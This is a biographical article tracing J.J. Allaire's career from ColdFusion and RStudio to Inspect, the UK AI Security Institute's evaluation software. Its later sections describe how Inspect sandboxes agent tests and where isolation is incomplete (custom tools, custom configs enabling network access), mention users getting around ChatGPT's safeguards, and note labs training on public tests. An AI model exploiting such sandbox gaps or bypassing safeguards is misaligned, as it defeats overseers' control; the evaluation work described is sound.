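# J.J. Allaire: from ColdFusion and RStudio to software for testing AI models

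## ColdFusion, Onfolio and Lose It!, 1995 to 2009

J.J. (Joseph J.) Allaire is an American software engineer. In 1995 he created ColdFusion, an early system for building websites on top of databases, and in 2009 he founded RStudio (now Posit), a company that makes tools for statistical work. Between the two, he worked on three smaller products: a research tool, a blog editor and a dieting app. From 2024 he led the development of Inspect, the software that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, uses to test AI models.

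Anyone may read, use, change and share the code of open-source software under a public licence. The owner of proprietary software controls its code, and customers usually pay for permission to run the program. The products J.J. sold before 2009 were proprietary. Most of what he has written since then is open source, including Inspect, which is software for AI evaluations, or structured tests of what an AI model can do or how it behaves.

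### ColdFusion

In 1995 most web pages were plain files. An author wrote the page in HTML, which uses tags to mark headings, lists and links for the browser, and the server sent the same file to every visitor. This worked for a brochure but much less well for a shop, which had to edit a page by hand whenever a price changed, even if it already kept its prices in a database. The alternative was a separate program that fetched the data and generated the HTML, but the shop needed someone who knew a language such as Perl to write it.

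Many of the people building websites did not. They came from page layout, graphic design or spreadsheet work, according to Allaire Corporation's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (1999), the document in which J.J.'s company described itself to prospective shareholders. They could write HTML tags, so ColdFusion gave them more tags. Its language, ColdFusion Markup Language or CFML, looks like HTML and sits in the same page, but the server carries out the CFML tags before the page goes anywhere. A page that lists a shop's products needs only a few lines:

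```
<cfquery name="catalogue" datasource="shop">
  SELECT product, price FROM products
</cfquery>
<ul>
<cfoutput query="catalogue">
  <li>#product#: #price# dollars</li>
</cfoutput>
</ul>
```

When a visitor clicks a link to this page, the browser sends a request to the web server. The web server hands the page to the ColdFusion server, along with anything the visitor has typed into a form. ColdFusion then works through the page. At the `cfquery` tag it sends the enclosed line, written in the standard database language SQL, to the database that the site's owner has registered as "shop", and it stores the rows that come back under the name "catalogue". At the `cfoutput` tag it repeats the enclosed line once for each row, putting that row's values in place of the words between hash signs. If the table holds two products, ordinary HTML is all that remains:

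```
<ul>
  <li>Kettle: 25 dollars</li>
  <li>Lamp: 40 dollars</li>
</ul>
```

ColdFusion returns this to the web server, which passes it to the browser. The visitor sees neither the query nor the special tags. If the shop adds a third product to its table, the next visitor gets a list of three without anyone editing the page. CFML tags could also send e-mail, work with files on the server or connect to a company's other systems, so an author could do much of this work without learning each system's programming interface.

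Pages containing CFML depended on a server that could run it, and Allaire Corporation's main business was selling that server. By its own count, the company had sold more than 30,000 ColdFusion server licences by January 1999, and it listed Boeing, Intel and the US Internal Revenue Service among its customers. Not every licence sold meant a running website, but the product had clearly found a market.

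### Allaire Corporation

J.J. had been doing software engineering for several private companies since 1993. In May 1995, he founded his own company in Minnesota. It spent $188,000 and distributed a first version of ColdFusion that year, but had no revenue until it delivered version 1.5 in February 1996.

The company's first employee was Charles Teague, a political science graduate of Macalester College in St. Paul, which J.J. had also attended. J.J. hired him to answer the phones for $12 an hour, according to a 2015 VentureFizz profile of Teague. Teague turned down graduate school for the job and worked his way up to lead the ColdFusion product team. He was involved in nearly everything J.J. did over the following decade.

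Accounts differ on who besides J.J. was a founder of Allaire Corporation. The company named only J.J. in its filing. In an interview with Warner, *Lose it! creator on turning an app into a business*, Teague also counted J.J.'s younger brother Jeremy, and Internet News' *Allaire Founders Tackle Web Collaboration* describes a colleague, Adam Berrey, as a founder. These accounts are consistent if J.J. started the company and the others helped him build it. Jeremy was not among the twelve officers and directors listed in the January 1999 filing, but two years later he was the company's chief technology officer.

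The company moved to Cambridge, Massachusetts, in 1996, according to its own statement to the US securities regulator. VentureFizz dates both the move and an investment from the venture capital firm Polaris to 1997, but the company's statement is more reliable, and a Polaris partner had been on the board since June 1996.

In January 1997 J.J., then 27, stepped down as chief executive but stayed on as chairman and took charge of technology and products. David Orfao, who had run sales at two other software firms, became chief executive the following month. J.J. later said that management and proprietary software were among the things that had disappointed him about these years.

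The company's revenue grew from $2.4 million in 1996 to $7.7 million in 1997, and reached $13.9 million in the first nine months of 1998. Its net losses over the same periods were $1.7 million, $7.4 million and $8.0 million. The largest expense was sales and marketing, on which the company spent 83% of revenue in those nine months of 1998, compared with 24% on research and development. Part of the revenue growth came from HomeSite, an HTML editor the company acquired in March 1997. It distributed HomeSite widely, hoping that people who began with static pages would move up to ColdFusion.

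Allaire Corporation had $1.9 million in cash left at the end of September 1998. In its initial public offering, it planned to sell 2.2 million new shares at $15 to $17 each, which would raise about $32 million after costs at the middle of that range. The shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange in January 1999.

Allaire Corporation remained independent for two more years. On 16 January 2001, Macromedia, the San Francisco company behind the Flash player and the web-design program Dreamweaver, agreed to buy it. Allaire then employed more than 550 people. Macromedia (2001) valued the deal at about $360 million and offered 0.2 of its own shares plus $3 in cash for each Allaire share. Olavsrud (2001), in *Macromedia Snaps Up Allaire*, interpreted the purchase as a move against Adobe, whose GoLive competed with Dreamweaver. Allaire may also have had its own reasons to sell. In the announcement,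 it listed the risk that it had misunderstood what affected its results in the third quarter of 2000, which suggests that those results were poor.

Jeremy became Macromedia's chief technology officer. The announcement does not mention J.J. The merger closed on 20 March, according to a second notice from Macromedia (2001). Adobe bought Macromedia in 2005 and still sells ColdFusion as a proprietary product. It issued updates as recently as October 2026.

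### Onfolio and Windows Live Writer

J.J. left Macromedia with no particular plan. He told Internet News that he is drawn to projects by problems he feels himself and sees other people having. The next such problem was research on the web, where finding a page had become much easier than keeping track of it. In 2002 he founded Onfolio in Cambridge with Teague and Berrey, and in March 2004 they released a program also called Onfolio.

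Onfolio appeared as a pane on the left side of Microsoft's Internet Explorer browser. Users could save a link, a snippet of text, a document or a whole page into a folder and add comments, and the program recorded any authorship and copyright details it could find. It could then turn a folder's contents into a report, as a Word document, a web page or an RSS feed (a stream of updates to which other programs can subscribe). Unlike a bookmark, which holds only an address, a saved copy remained available if the original page disappeared. In the launch announcement, carried in Search Engine Journal's *Onfolio Web Tool Launches*, J.J. argued that search engines kept improving while most people still struggled to organise what they found.

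The company remained small, and its founders funded it. On 7 March 2006 Microsoft (2006) announced that it had bought Onfolio's assets and built the technology into an add-in for its Windows Live Toolbar. The program had cost between $30 and $149, depending on the version, but would now be free, according to Gilbane's *Onfolio*, which relied on the *Boston Globe*. *Acquisition Adds RSS Feeds to Windows Live Toolbar* (2006), in Redmond Channel Partner, reported that J.J. and his staff would move to Microsoft's headquarters in Redmond. The size of that staff is uncertain, since the *Globe* reported six people and Teague remembers the company growing to about twelve.

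Gilbane thought Microsoft was acquiring J.J. as much as his product. Teague rejected that idea when Warner asked whether the sale had been a way of hiring the team. He said Onfolio had users who loved it and a second product in development, a blog editor called Writer, which he believed interested Microsoft a great deal. Microsoft did not mention Writer in its announcement, but its *Blogging with Windows Live Writer* (2007) records that the Onfolio group was still working on the program a year later, under J.J. and Teague. Both explanations are therefore partly true, since Microsoft got both the unfinished program and the people who could finish it.

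Windows Live Writer began at Onfolio, although some accounts have J.J. creating it at Microsoft. Blogging services of the time gave users a bare text box, and a writer had to press a preview button to see how a post would look. Writer was a desktop program that worked more like Microsoft Word. It downloaded the blog's style sheets, the files that set fonts, colours and spacing, so that the author could type into a page that looked like the finished post. It also handled the fiddly steps of publishing images and video. To detect a blog's style, it sometimes had to publish a temporary post there, which produced visible errors in the first test version. The second test version asked the user's permission first. Other developers could extend the program with plug-ins.

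Windows Live Writer was first released in 2006, if test versions count. Johnston (2006), in *Microsoft Begins Beta of Blog Editor*, reported on 15 August 2006 that the first test version was out, and quoted J.J.'s post about it. Microsoft's *Windows Live Writer Beta 1* (2006), from the same week, names him as the program's architect. The second test version followed at the end of May 2007. Histories that give 2007 as the starting date leave out more than four months of 2006 when anyone could download and use the program.

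The Microsoft manager Dolin (2015) wrote in *Live Writer is now Open Source* that the original team included J.J., Teague, Joe Cheng, Spike Washburn and Jeremy Allaire. Dolin probably listed Jeremy by mistake. Jeremy had founded the online video company Brightcove in 2004, and the accounts from 2006 and 2007 do not mention him.

Microsoft turned to apps for Windows 8 and stopped developing Live Writer after the 2012 version. Two years later, Dolin recalled, data from WordPress.com suggested that it was still the most popular Windows application for writing posts to that service. By January 2015 about half a dozen Microsoft engineers had volunteered to save it in their spare time, and an appeal within the company brought in about fifty more. Google wanted to switch off an old interface that Live Writer needed for posting to Google's Blogger service, and it agreed to give the volunteers only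 until early December.

The volunteers released the code that month as Open Live Writer, version 0.5, and gave the project to the .NET Foundation, which supports open-source software built with Microsoft's programming tools. The code carries the MIT licence, which lets anyone reuse it with few conditions. In Microsoft's *Windows Live Writer lives on as Open Live Writer!*, an employee recalled suggesting such a release internally in April 2014. Credit for the release belongs to people like Dolin and Scott Hanselman, who helped lead the effort. In *Announcing Open Live Writer*, Hanselman thanked colleagues for code, logistics and legal work. J.J. owed much of his reputation to the program, but he had left Microsoft years before and apparently had no part in opening the code.

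### FitNow and Lose It!

In 2008 Apple was about to let outside developers sell software for the iPhone, and J.J. wanted to find out whether his next company should be in that business. He decided to learn the platform by writing an app for it. He and the designer Paul DiCristina released the app, Lose It!, late that year.

Users of the app set a weight-loss goal and receive a daily calorie budget. They log every meal and snack, with the help of a food database, and also log exercise, which offsets the calories they eat. Teague compared it to showing people their bank balance before asking them to spend sensibly. He said much of the app's effect came from surprises, such as how long it takes to work off a couple of biscuits on a treadmill.

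J.J. considered the experiment over once the app existed and people liked it. He understood the iPhone and had other companies in mind. Teague had left Microsoft for General Catalyst, a Boston venture capital firm, where he was studying the mobile market and growing tired of deal-making. J.J. suggested that he take over Lose It!, but Teague was unconvinced until J.J. gave him the password to the app's feedback address. It held thousands of unanswered messages, and Teague told Warner that "every email was a love letter". Teague left General Catalyst in early 2009 to run the app full time.

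The two men split the ownership of the business, though Teague has declined to say in what proportions, and its parent company was named FitNow. Teague is therefore a co-founder of both FitNow and Onfolio, although J.J. wrote the original app without him. Huang, in *LoseIt, With 10M+ Users, Looks to Turn Weight Loss App Into Big*, also lists Stax Networks among J.J.'s firms from these years, which the software company CloudBees later bought.

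Lose It! began as an exercise in learning to program a phone. Apple featured it in a television advertisement in 2009, and by March 2012 the company, which still had only four people, claimed more than ten million users. It also claimed that 86 percent of active users had lost weight, 12.3 pounds on average. This is weaker evidence for the app than it seems, because people who fail at a diet tend to stop logging their meals and are then no longer counted. Substantial revenue came later, from a premium version at $39.99 a year, which had more than half a million subscribers by the time Teague spoke to Warner. The publisher Ziff Davis (2022) bought the business in the second quarter of 2022 for an undisclosed amount.

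By then Teague was working with J.J. again. Wellfound's profile of the dieting business Lose It! lists Teague as its executive chairman and as a software architect at RStudio, which J.J. had started in 2009.

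## RStudio, Posit and Quarto, 2009 to 2023

J.J.'s interest in computers began with statistics. As an undergraduate he studied economics and political science and used the statistical packages SAS and SPSS, as he told Rickert (2016) in *Interview with J.J. Allaire*. Around 2008 he was between jobs and looking for something open source to work on when he came across R, a free programming language for statistics and graphics that already had many users.

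He wanted open source because of what had happened to his earlier products. At an online event in December 2022, which Posit released as *Data Science Hangout* (2023), he said that the fate of proprietary software depends on the company behind it, that company's other products and "who that company gets acquired by". ColdFusion had been through two acquisitions by then. He also thought that any price, even a low one, kept some people from using his work. He wanted the work to last, and asked, "Is the work going to be around in 30 years or 40 years?" An open-source licence does not guarantee that, since someone still has to maintain the code, but it prevents an owner from ending a program by losing interest in it.

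### The RStudio IDE

An R user types commands into a console, and R responds to each one. The command `mean(prices)`, for example, produces the average of the numbers stored as `prices`. An analysis may need hundreds of commands, which the user has to save, correct and run again. SAS and R's *Plug for RStudio* (2011) describes how its author, a longtime SAS user, wrote commands in a text editor and copied them into R, and calls this system "clunky". Programs that combined the two steps existed, but each took a lot of time to learn.

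J.J. began building an integrated development environment (IDE) for R. An IDE is a program for writing, running and debugging code. After about nine months he realised that the job was too big for one person and recruited Joe Cheng, who had worked with him on Windows Live Writer. He warned Cheng that the project might never become a company, and Cheng said that was fine. Posit (2022) dates the founding of RStudio to 2009.

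RStudio (2011) released the first public version, a beta numbered 0.92, on 28 February 2011. Its open-source licence, the GNU AGPL, requires anyone who offers a modified version over a network to share the changes. In *RStudio* (2011), an abstract for that year's conference of R users, J.J. described the aim as a single workbench for beginners and experts. One window held the console, an editor for longer programs, the graphics, the help pages and a searchable history of past commands. Users could send lines from the editor straight to R, and the editor completed function names as they typed.

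RStudio ran either as a desktop program or on a server. According to Finley (2011), the team built it with HTML and JavaScript, the languages of web pages. In the desktop version, the interface and the R session that did the calculations ran on the same computer. In the server version, R ran on a remote machine and the user opened the same interface in a browser. A researcher could therefore work with data too large for their laptop, and several colleagues could share one powerful computer.

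Early users liked RStudio. In *RStudio*, Blackwell (2011), who had used R through the Emacs text editor for years, called the program "a huge improvement over the standard R GUI" (R's own graphical interface). His only complaint was that some keyboard shortcuts worked in RStudio's console but not in its editor.

### R Markdown

The first version of RStudio also supported Sweave, an older format for putting R code inside a document. Sweave documents used LaTeX, a typesetting language familiar to many scientists but few other people. R Markdown replaced LaTeX with Markdown, a much simpler notation in which asterisks around a word make it italic. By 2016 J.J. was the principal developer of the R Markdown package. It relies on two programs that other people created: knitr, by Yihui Xie, which runs the code, and Pandoc, which converts documents between formats.

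A short report on how long a kettle takes to boil could look like this:

````
---
output: html_document
---

```{r, echo=FALSE}
minutes <- c(3.1, 2.9, 3.4, 3.0)
```

On average, the kettle took `r mean(minutes)` minutes to boil.
````

The lines at the top request a web page. The block marked `{r}` stores four measurements, and `echo=FALSE` keeps the code itself out of the report. When the author renders the document, knitr runs the block and then works out the expression inside the sentence. It puts the result in the expression's place, leaving plain Markdown:

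```
On average, the kettle took 3.1 minutes to boil.
```

Pandoc then turns this text into HTML. For a Word document or a PDF, only this last step would differ. Code that draws a chart works the same way, except that knitr inserts an image.

Without such a system, the author would calculate the average in one program and type it into another. If a fifth measurement of 4.1 minutes then arrived, someone would have to remember to change the sentence. With it, the author adds the number to the list and renders the document again, and the average in the sentence changes to 3.3. A reader who has the file can also check how the author calculated the average.

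This matters in science because other people need to be able to repeat an analysis. J.J. told Rickert that researchers had often seen reproducible work as an extra burden, and that he wanted tools that made it easier than the alternative. For the same reason, he preferred to make code easier to write in RStudio rather than replace it with menus and buttons. An analysis done by clicking is hard to inspect, share or automate. He had taken a similar approach with ColdFusion, which gave web designers a simpler kind of code.

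### Python, TensorFlow and Quarto

Much of the software that data analysts wanted to use was not in R. J.J. thought of R as a convenient interface to such software, an idea he took from John Chambers's description of R's original concept. He worked extensively on R's links to Python, to the data-processing system Spark and to TensorFlow, Google's library for building neural networks, according to KNN's *Why RStudio is now Posit*. These packages let the user write R commands while the other system does the heavy calculation. In a 2018 conference keynote, J.J. presented the TensorFlow packages and explained what deep learning is and where R users might need it, according to Posit's *JJ Allaire*. In December 2022 he said that Python was probably ahead in deep learning, while R was better for statistical analysis, exploring data and communicating the results.

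R Markdown could run Python code too, but it was an R package, which made it an odd choice for someone who never used R. Around 2020 J.J. started Quarto, asking what he and his colleagues would do if they could build R Markdown again from the beginning. He announced it on 28 July 2022, according to RStudio's *J.J. Allaire*. In Quarto, a Python user could write the kettle report as follows:

````
---
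format: html
---

```{python}
#| echo: false
from statistics import mean
minutes = [3.1, 2.9, 3.4, 3.0]
```

On average, the kettle took `{python} mean(minutes)` minutes to boil.
````

The finished sentence is the same. The option that hides the code is now on its own line, but the larger change is in what runs the code. Quarto is a separate program that can pass the code to any of several engines. It can still use knitr for R, and it uses Jupyter for Python. Jupyter is an open-source system in which many Python users already write notebooks that mix code, text and results. Quarto accepts these notebooks as source files, so users don't have to copy their work into a new file. It also supports Julia and JavaScript, and Pandoc still does the final conversion.

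Most existing R Markdown documents work in Quarto without changes. J.J. continued to lead the project, and at a Python conference in New York in November 2023 he presented a way to turn notebooks into dashboards (*Dashboards with Jupyter and Quarto*, 2023). Posit has since begun rewriting parts of Quarto in the programming language Rust. In its *Benefit Corporation Annual Report* (2026), published in July, Posit said it expected to release a version of Quarto 2 to the public later that year.

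Posit laid Xie off at the end of 2023, although Quarto still depended on his software, knitr. In *Bye RStudio* (2024), he told readers who sponsored him that he would let them know when he no longer needed the money.

### Earning money from free software

In 2011 the team planned to earn money from support, training, consulting and hosting. By 2016 the company earned money mainly from paid versions of its server software. Most people could use the free products indefinitely, and J.J. told Rickert that he wanted it that way. Organisations tended to pay once they had many users or needed a lot of computing power, because the paid versions had extra features for work on that scale. The company also ran online services, including one that hosted interactive applications written in R.

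In its first public benefit report, for 2019, RStudio described the free and paid products as a "virtuous cycle". People learn the free tools and bring them to work, some of their employers buy the commercial products, and the revenue pays for more free software. More than 1,200 organisations were paying customers that year. In 2024 Posit counted more than 10,000 customers, although it may have counted them differently.

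The paid side has grown faster than the free side. RStudio spent more than half of its engineering resources on open source in 2019. The share was about 38% in May 2024, according to Posit's *Benefit Corporation Annual Report* (2024), and about 35% that December. But the company also grew, and the staff numbers in the reports suggest that the free side has stayed roughly the same size. The project teams listed for 2019 add up to 37 full-time posts, and those for May 2026 to 51, but 16 of the 51 are for Positron, a newer IDE for R and Python, which leaves 35 for the other projects. These totals are rough because some projects have no staff figure.

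Anyone can read Positron's code, but it is not open source in the usual sense because its licence, the Elastic License 2.0, forbids offering the program to others as a hosted service. Posit nevertheless describes it under the heading of free and open-source software. The RStudio IDE remains open source and had five full-time developers in May 2026.

### A public benefit corporation with a new name

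RStudio gave away its main products and had to persuade users that it would keep doing so. In 2019 it became a public benefit corporation, a US company whose charter obliges its directors to weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. J.J. announced and explained the change in *RStudio, PBC*, a letter dated 29 January 2020. He warned that companies often have to pursue growth and returns to shareholders even "against the interests of their own customers", and said users should be wary of the motives of software companies, especially those whose tools they depend on.

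RStudio's stated purpose is to make free, open-source tools for people who analyse data, do research or write about technical subjects. Under Delaware law, the directors must balance that purpose against shareholders' financial interests and the interests of others the company affects. The company must also report on its progress to shareholders at least every two years. The non-profit B Lab separately certified RStudio, scoring it 86.1 on a test with a pass mark of 80.

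The trade publication DevClass saw the change partly as a response to concerns that RStudio had too much influence over R. The new charter could address only part of that concern. It restricted what the directors could do with the company, but it gave R users no vote, and J.J. and the company's president, Tareef Kawaf, each still held more than 5% of the shares. The charter also didn't rule out a sale, but J.J. did at the company's conference in July 2022, where he spoke alongside his chief scientist, Hadley Wickham. According to the transcript of *RStudio 2022 and beyond*, he joked that founders who open a talk with their "journey so far" are usually about to announce an acquisition, and then said of his own company that this "will never happen".

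J.J. and Wickham announced the company's new name in *RStudio is becoming Posit*, dated 27 July 2022. They explained that the old name came from an IDE that was at first mainly for R users. The company's paid products had supported Python for more than two years, but the old name made it harder to interest companies whose analysts used Python, according to The Digital Insider's *RStudio changes name to Posit*. To posit something is to put it forward for discussion, which J.J. and Wickham thought a fair description of what data scientists do. The company adopted the name that November and kept "RStudio" for the IDE. J.J. and Wickham denied that they were abandoning R and said that most of their open-source software would continue to be for it.

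### Management and succession

J.J. told the Hangout audience that one of his best career decisions was to stop managing. In his late thirties (roughly 2007 to 2009, based on his age in 1997), he recognised that he disliked management and entrepreneurship. He was still willing to help start companies, but was "absolutely not going to do that part" and would go ahead only if he found partners who wanted to do it. He said founders easily get drawn into other work, as he had the first two times.

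RStudio followed this rule. J.J. had the title of chief executive, but in 2016 he told Rickert that Kawaf really ran the company. J.J. spent more than 80% of his time writing software and attended few regular meetings. Besides R Markdown and the IDE, he maintained packages for interactive charts and contributed to Rcpp, which lets R programmers use fast code written in C++. Other people led some of the company's best-known work. Wickham, for example, led the tidyverse, a set of packages that many people use to organise and plot data. J.J. gave him most of the credit for making the R community more welcoming to beginners.

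J.J. and Wickham wanted the company to still exist in a hundred years. When the Hangout's host asked how, J.J. put the right legal structure first and succession second. He said four or five people were leading Posit, and "we're all going to get old". He thought many organisations with sound finances and the right incentives still failed because they had not prepared successors. He proposed identifying successors early and giving them room to learn the work.

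Kawaf replaced J.J. as Posit's chief executive between May 2024 and May 2025. J.J. signed the annual report of 29 May 2024 as chief executive, but in Posit's *Benefit Corporation Annual Report* (2025), dated 30 May, he signed as founder and executive chair, and Kawaf as president and chief executive. Profiles that still call J.J. chief executive are out of date. The opening messages in the two reports do not explain the change, though J.J. had by then begun working with the UK AI Safety Institute. Kawaf had already been running the company for years, so the new titles reflected an existing arrangement. They did not yet settle who would follow the founding generation.

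### Early remarks on language models

A few weeks after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, someone at the Hangout asked J.J. about such tools. He found the progress exciting but worried that companies were rushing products out because they were new and impressive. He said that ChatGPT's makers did not have full control of it, and that users could get around its safeguards to obtain answers the safeguards were meant to block. He thought technologists had not considered the wider social, political and economic consequences, and said, "I think we're going a little too fast."

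He again discussed large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, in podcast interviews. He talked about their limitations in Brighton Park's *Open Source Software*, from July 2023. The host of KNN asked him how an advocate of open source views models that companies keep private.

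## Building Inspect at the UK AI Safety Institute, 2024 and 2025

By the spring of 2024 J.J. was building software for the UK AI Safety Institute (AISI), which tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities. It became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. The institute was small when J.J. arrived. Its *Fourth progress report*, from May 2024, mentions a technical team of more than 30 researchers. In April the team had run tests on cyber attacks, chemistry and biology, models' safeguards and autonomous systems.

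J.J. led the development of Inspect as a staff engineer, according to the biographical note in Allaire's *Case study* (2024), which the open-technology organisation OpenUK published under his name. Husain (2025), in *Inspect AI, An OSS Python Library For LLM Evals*, calls the period a sabbatical, which fits because J.J. was still Posit's chief executive when AISI released Inspect in May 2024.

J.J. has explained why he created Inspect, but he does not seem to have said publicly why he went to work for the British government. In a statement AISI published in June 2026, he said he wanted to give governments, researchers and AI companies "a strong technical foundation" for testing models together. Like the role he had made for himself at RStudio, the job let him concentrate on software while other people ran the organisation.

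### Why evaluations needed shared software

Testing a language model takes a fair amount of code to send it questions, collect the answers, decide which are correct and calculate a score. Most organisations wrote their own and did not share it. In *Announcing Inspect Evals*, Allaire argued that this led to duplicated work and too little peer review, and that people ran fewer evaluations than they would have liked.

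It also made scores hard to compare, because small programming decisions affect them. According to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.scorer*, one of Inspect's own rules for marking numbers ignores a dollar sign but not a percent sign, so if the correct answer is 60, it accepts "$60" and rejects "60%". Another programmer might reasonably accept both. Two organisations could then report different scores for the same answers from the same model, and nobody could find the cause without seeing both programs.

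J.J. told Husain's students that the main motivation for Inspect was to make evaluations reproducible. He had wanted the same for data analysis when he worked on R Markdown. A test in Inspect is a short Python program that anyone with a copy and access to a model can run with one command.

### Datasets, solvers and scorers

An Inspect evaluation has three parts. The dataset holds the questions and the correct answers, the solver determines how the model works on each question, and the scorer grades the result.

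The older front page of UK AISI's *Inspect* documentation introduced these parts with the Sally-Anne test, which psychologists use to find out whether someone understands that another person can hold a false belief. A dataset for such a test could be a file of 100 short stories, beginning like this:

```
input,target
"Anna puts her keys in the drawer and goes out. Ben moves them to the shelf. Where will Anna look first?",drawer
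```

The rest of the evaluation fits in a few lines:

```
from inspect_ai import Task, task
from inspect_ai.solver import generate, self_critique
from inspect_ai.scorer import model_graded_fact
from inspect_ai.dataset import csv_dataset

@task
def false_beliefs():
    return Task(
        dataset=csv_dataset("stories.csv"),
        solver=[generate(), self_critique()],
        scorer=model_graded_fact(),
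    )
```

The solver here has two steps. `generate()` sends the question to the model and records its answer. Suppose the model answers "the shelf", because that is where the keys are. `self_critique()` then asks a model to criticize that answer, and the criticism might be that Anna did not see Ben move the keys. Inspect adds the criticism to the conversation and asks the first model for a better answer, and it now answers "the drawer". Under the standard instructions, the model should repeat its original answer if it was already correct, according to UK AISI's *Solvers*.

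The scorer, `model_graded_fact()`, grades only the final answer, using a model to check whether it agrees with the target, "drawer". Inspect also has a simpler scorer, `includes()`, which checks whether the target appears anywhere in the answer. It costs less to run, but it would mark "Anna will not look in the drawer" as correct.

Suppose the model gets 75 of the 100 stories right. Inspect counts each correct answer as 1 and each wrong answer as 0, and reports the average as the accuracy. It also reports a standard error, which estimates how much the accuracy would typically vary if the tester used a different 100 stories of the same kind:

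```
accuracy       = 75 / 100 = 0.75
variance       = (75 × 0.25² + 25 × 0.75²) / 99 ≈ 0.1894
standard error = √(0.1894 / 100) ≈ 0.044
```

The variance measures how far the scores lie from the average. Each of the 75 correct answers is 0.25 above the average, and each of the 25 wrong ones is 0.75 below it. Dividing by 99 instead of 100 is the usual correction for estimating variance from a sample.

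For right-or-wrong scores, UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics* also recommends calculating a range called the Wilson interval. Here the 95% range is about 0.66 to 0.82, so a second model that got 80 stories right would not clearly be better than the first.

The standard error covers only the chance involved in choosing questions, not mistakes by the scorer. By default, the model under test also criticises and grades its own answers. The grader sees the correct answer, which helps, but a weak model can still misjudge whether two phrases mean the same thing. Users can avoid this by choosing a stronger model as the grader.

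Because the parts are separate, a researcher can change one and leave the others alone. Removing `self_critique()` and running the test again would show how much the second attempt helps. To test a different model, the researcher only changes its name in the command:

```
inspect eval stories.py --model openai/gpt-6-luna
```

Researchers can also replace Inspect's ready-made steps with their own Python function, as J.J. showed Husain's students. The function can call the model in a loop and determine the next step after each reply.

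### Agents, sandboxes and logs

Many of the abilities that worry AISI do not show up in short answers. To find out whether a model can break into a computer, a tester has to let it act as an agent, working over many steps with tools such as a command line or web browser.

The current edition of the documentation, UK AISI's *Inspect*, describes an example "capture the flag" exercise in which an agent has to find hidden text on a Linux machine. The model cannot run commands itself, so it writes a request to use a tool. Inspect carries out the request and adds the result to the conversation, and the model uses that result to write its next request. The agent may submit up to three answers, and Inspect stops the attempt when the conversation reaches 30 messages. The scorer then checks whether the agent's answer contains the hidden text.

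An agent's commands could delete files or reach other machines, so Inspect can run them in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. Each question gets its own sandbox, which keeps one attempt from interfering with another. Inspect runs outside the sandbox and sends commands into it. The isolation is incomplete because a custom tool also runs outside the sandbox unless its author explicitly sends its work there.

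Inspect's basic sandbox uses Docker, a common program for running software in isolated containers. By default the container has no network connection. UK AISI's *Sandboxing* warns that a custom configuration replaces this default, so users who supply one must turn the network off again. Otherwise the agent may be able to reach the internet.

In August 2025, AISI released more sandboxing options in *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*. One uses Kubernetes, a system for managing many containers, to build larger test environments. Another uses virtual machines, which isolate an agent more strongly and suit riskier tests. Existing products had been too restrictive for AISI's purposes. Some, for example, could run Python code safely but gave the agent no access to the internet or files.

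Inspect can also pause an agent before a sensitive action, such as submitting a form on a website, so that the operator can approve the action, reject it or end the test.

Inspect saves a log of each run, which identifies the model and solver and records every question, answer, score and error, along with the amount of text the model processed. For an agent, the log also includes the full transcript of messages, tool requests and results. Users can read the log in a viewer that opens in a browser, starting from a table of results and clicking on a question to see what happened. This helps them spot cases where a model failed only because a tool crashed or the scorer misread a correct answer. The viewer can also turn a set of results into a website for others to examine.

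Inspect also has features for running large evaluations. It can send many questions at once, and if a connection fails halfway through, it can resume without repeating the finished questions. It can also test agents built with other software. When such an agent sends a request to one of OpenAI's models, Inspect intercepts it, passes it to the model the tester chose, and logs the exchange.

J.J. wanted Inspect to remain a program for evaluations. Husain thought its agent tools could be useful for ordinary applications too, but J.J. answered, "I don't want to steer people towards using them for other things." When discussing the web browser tool, he conceded that other uses might be all right.

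### The public release and Inspect Evals

AISI released Inspect on 10 May 2024 under the permissive MIT licence. The UK government's *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* (2024) described it as the first AI safety testing platform from a state-backed body to be released for wider use. Michelle Donelan, then the technology secretary, said she had approved the release. AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, hoped that other institutes, researchers and academics would build on Inspect. The announcement credited "some of the UK's leading AI minds" and did not mention J.J.

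Inspect provided tools for running tests but included few tests. In November 2024 J.J. announced Inspect Evals, a separate collection of ready-made evaluations that AISI had worked on for several months with Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute. The first release contained dozens of evaluations, on subjects from mathematics and coding to cybersecurity, and more than a dozen users had already contributed some. It included several tests for agents, such as SWE-bench, in which a model tries to fix real software problems. These tests had been slow and complicated to set up, but users could now start them with one command.

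People often confuse Inspect with Inspect Evals. J.J. led the AISI team that developed Inspect, while Arcadia Impact runs the Inspect Evals collection under a contract with AISI. Jay, the collection's head of technology and standards, explained the arrangement in an online discussion and admitted it was "pretty confusing".

Jay also raised a problem with publishing evaluations. AI companies can train their models on a public test, or keep adjusting the models until their scores improve. Jay suggested asking before each release whether that would be acceptable. It might even be welcome for a test of moral reasoning, but for a test of advanced mathematics, the harm from faster AI progress might outweigh the benefit of knowing more about what models can do. This is a reason not to publish some tests, but a much weaker reason not to publish Inspect, since an organisation can run secret questions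 on open-source software.

### Apollo Research's switch to Inspect

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests advanced models and studies their risks, provides the best early evidence of how Inspect worked outside the institute. It had already run tens of thousands of test questions with its own evaluation software. On 13 November 2024, after a three-month trial, it announced in *Apollo is adopting Inspect* that it would build all its new evaluations with Inspect.

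Apollo had begun the trial with doubts. It would have less control over the basic design, part of which it already disagreed with. Its own software put more emphasis than Inspect on type safety, a way of catching certain programming mistakes early, and Apollo feared that such differences could slow its work. Software for many users also tends to be more complicated than software for one team, and AISI's developers might not prioritize the features Apollo needed. Moving the existing tests to Inspect could take weeks and introduce bugs.

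On the other hand, Apollo would no longer have to solve problems that every evaluation team faces. Apollo had found it "quite painful" to rewrite its tests for partners who used different software. If everyone used Inspect, teams could exchange tests directly and discuss them in the same terms. This benefit depends on how many teams adopt Inspect, which may be why Apollo encouraged others to use it.

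The trial reduced several of the doubts. Apollo ran into various issues but considered none of them fundamental. It was particularly impressed with J.J.'s team, which often answered complex questions within minutes or hours and had many requested features ready by the next morning. Apollo expected the team to maintain Inspect for at least a few years.

Much of the case for switching therefore depended on the team behind Inspect, which could lose its people or its funding. The open-source licence offers some protection, since Apollo could keep using and changing the code if AISI stopped developing it. J.J. had preferred open source for much the same reason after seeing what happened to his proprietary products.

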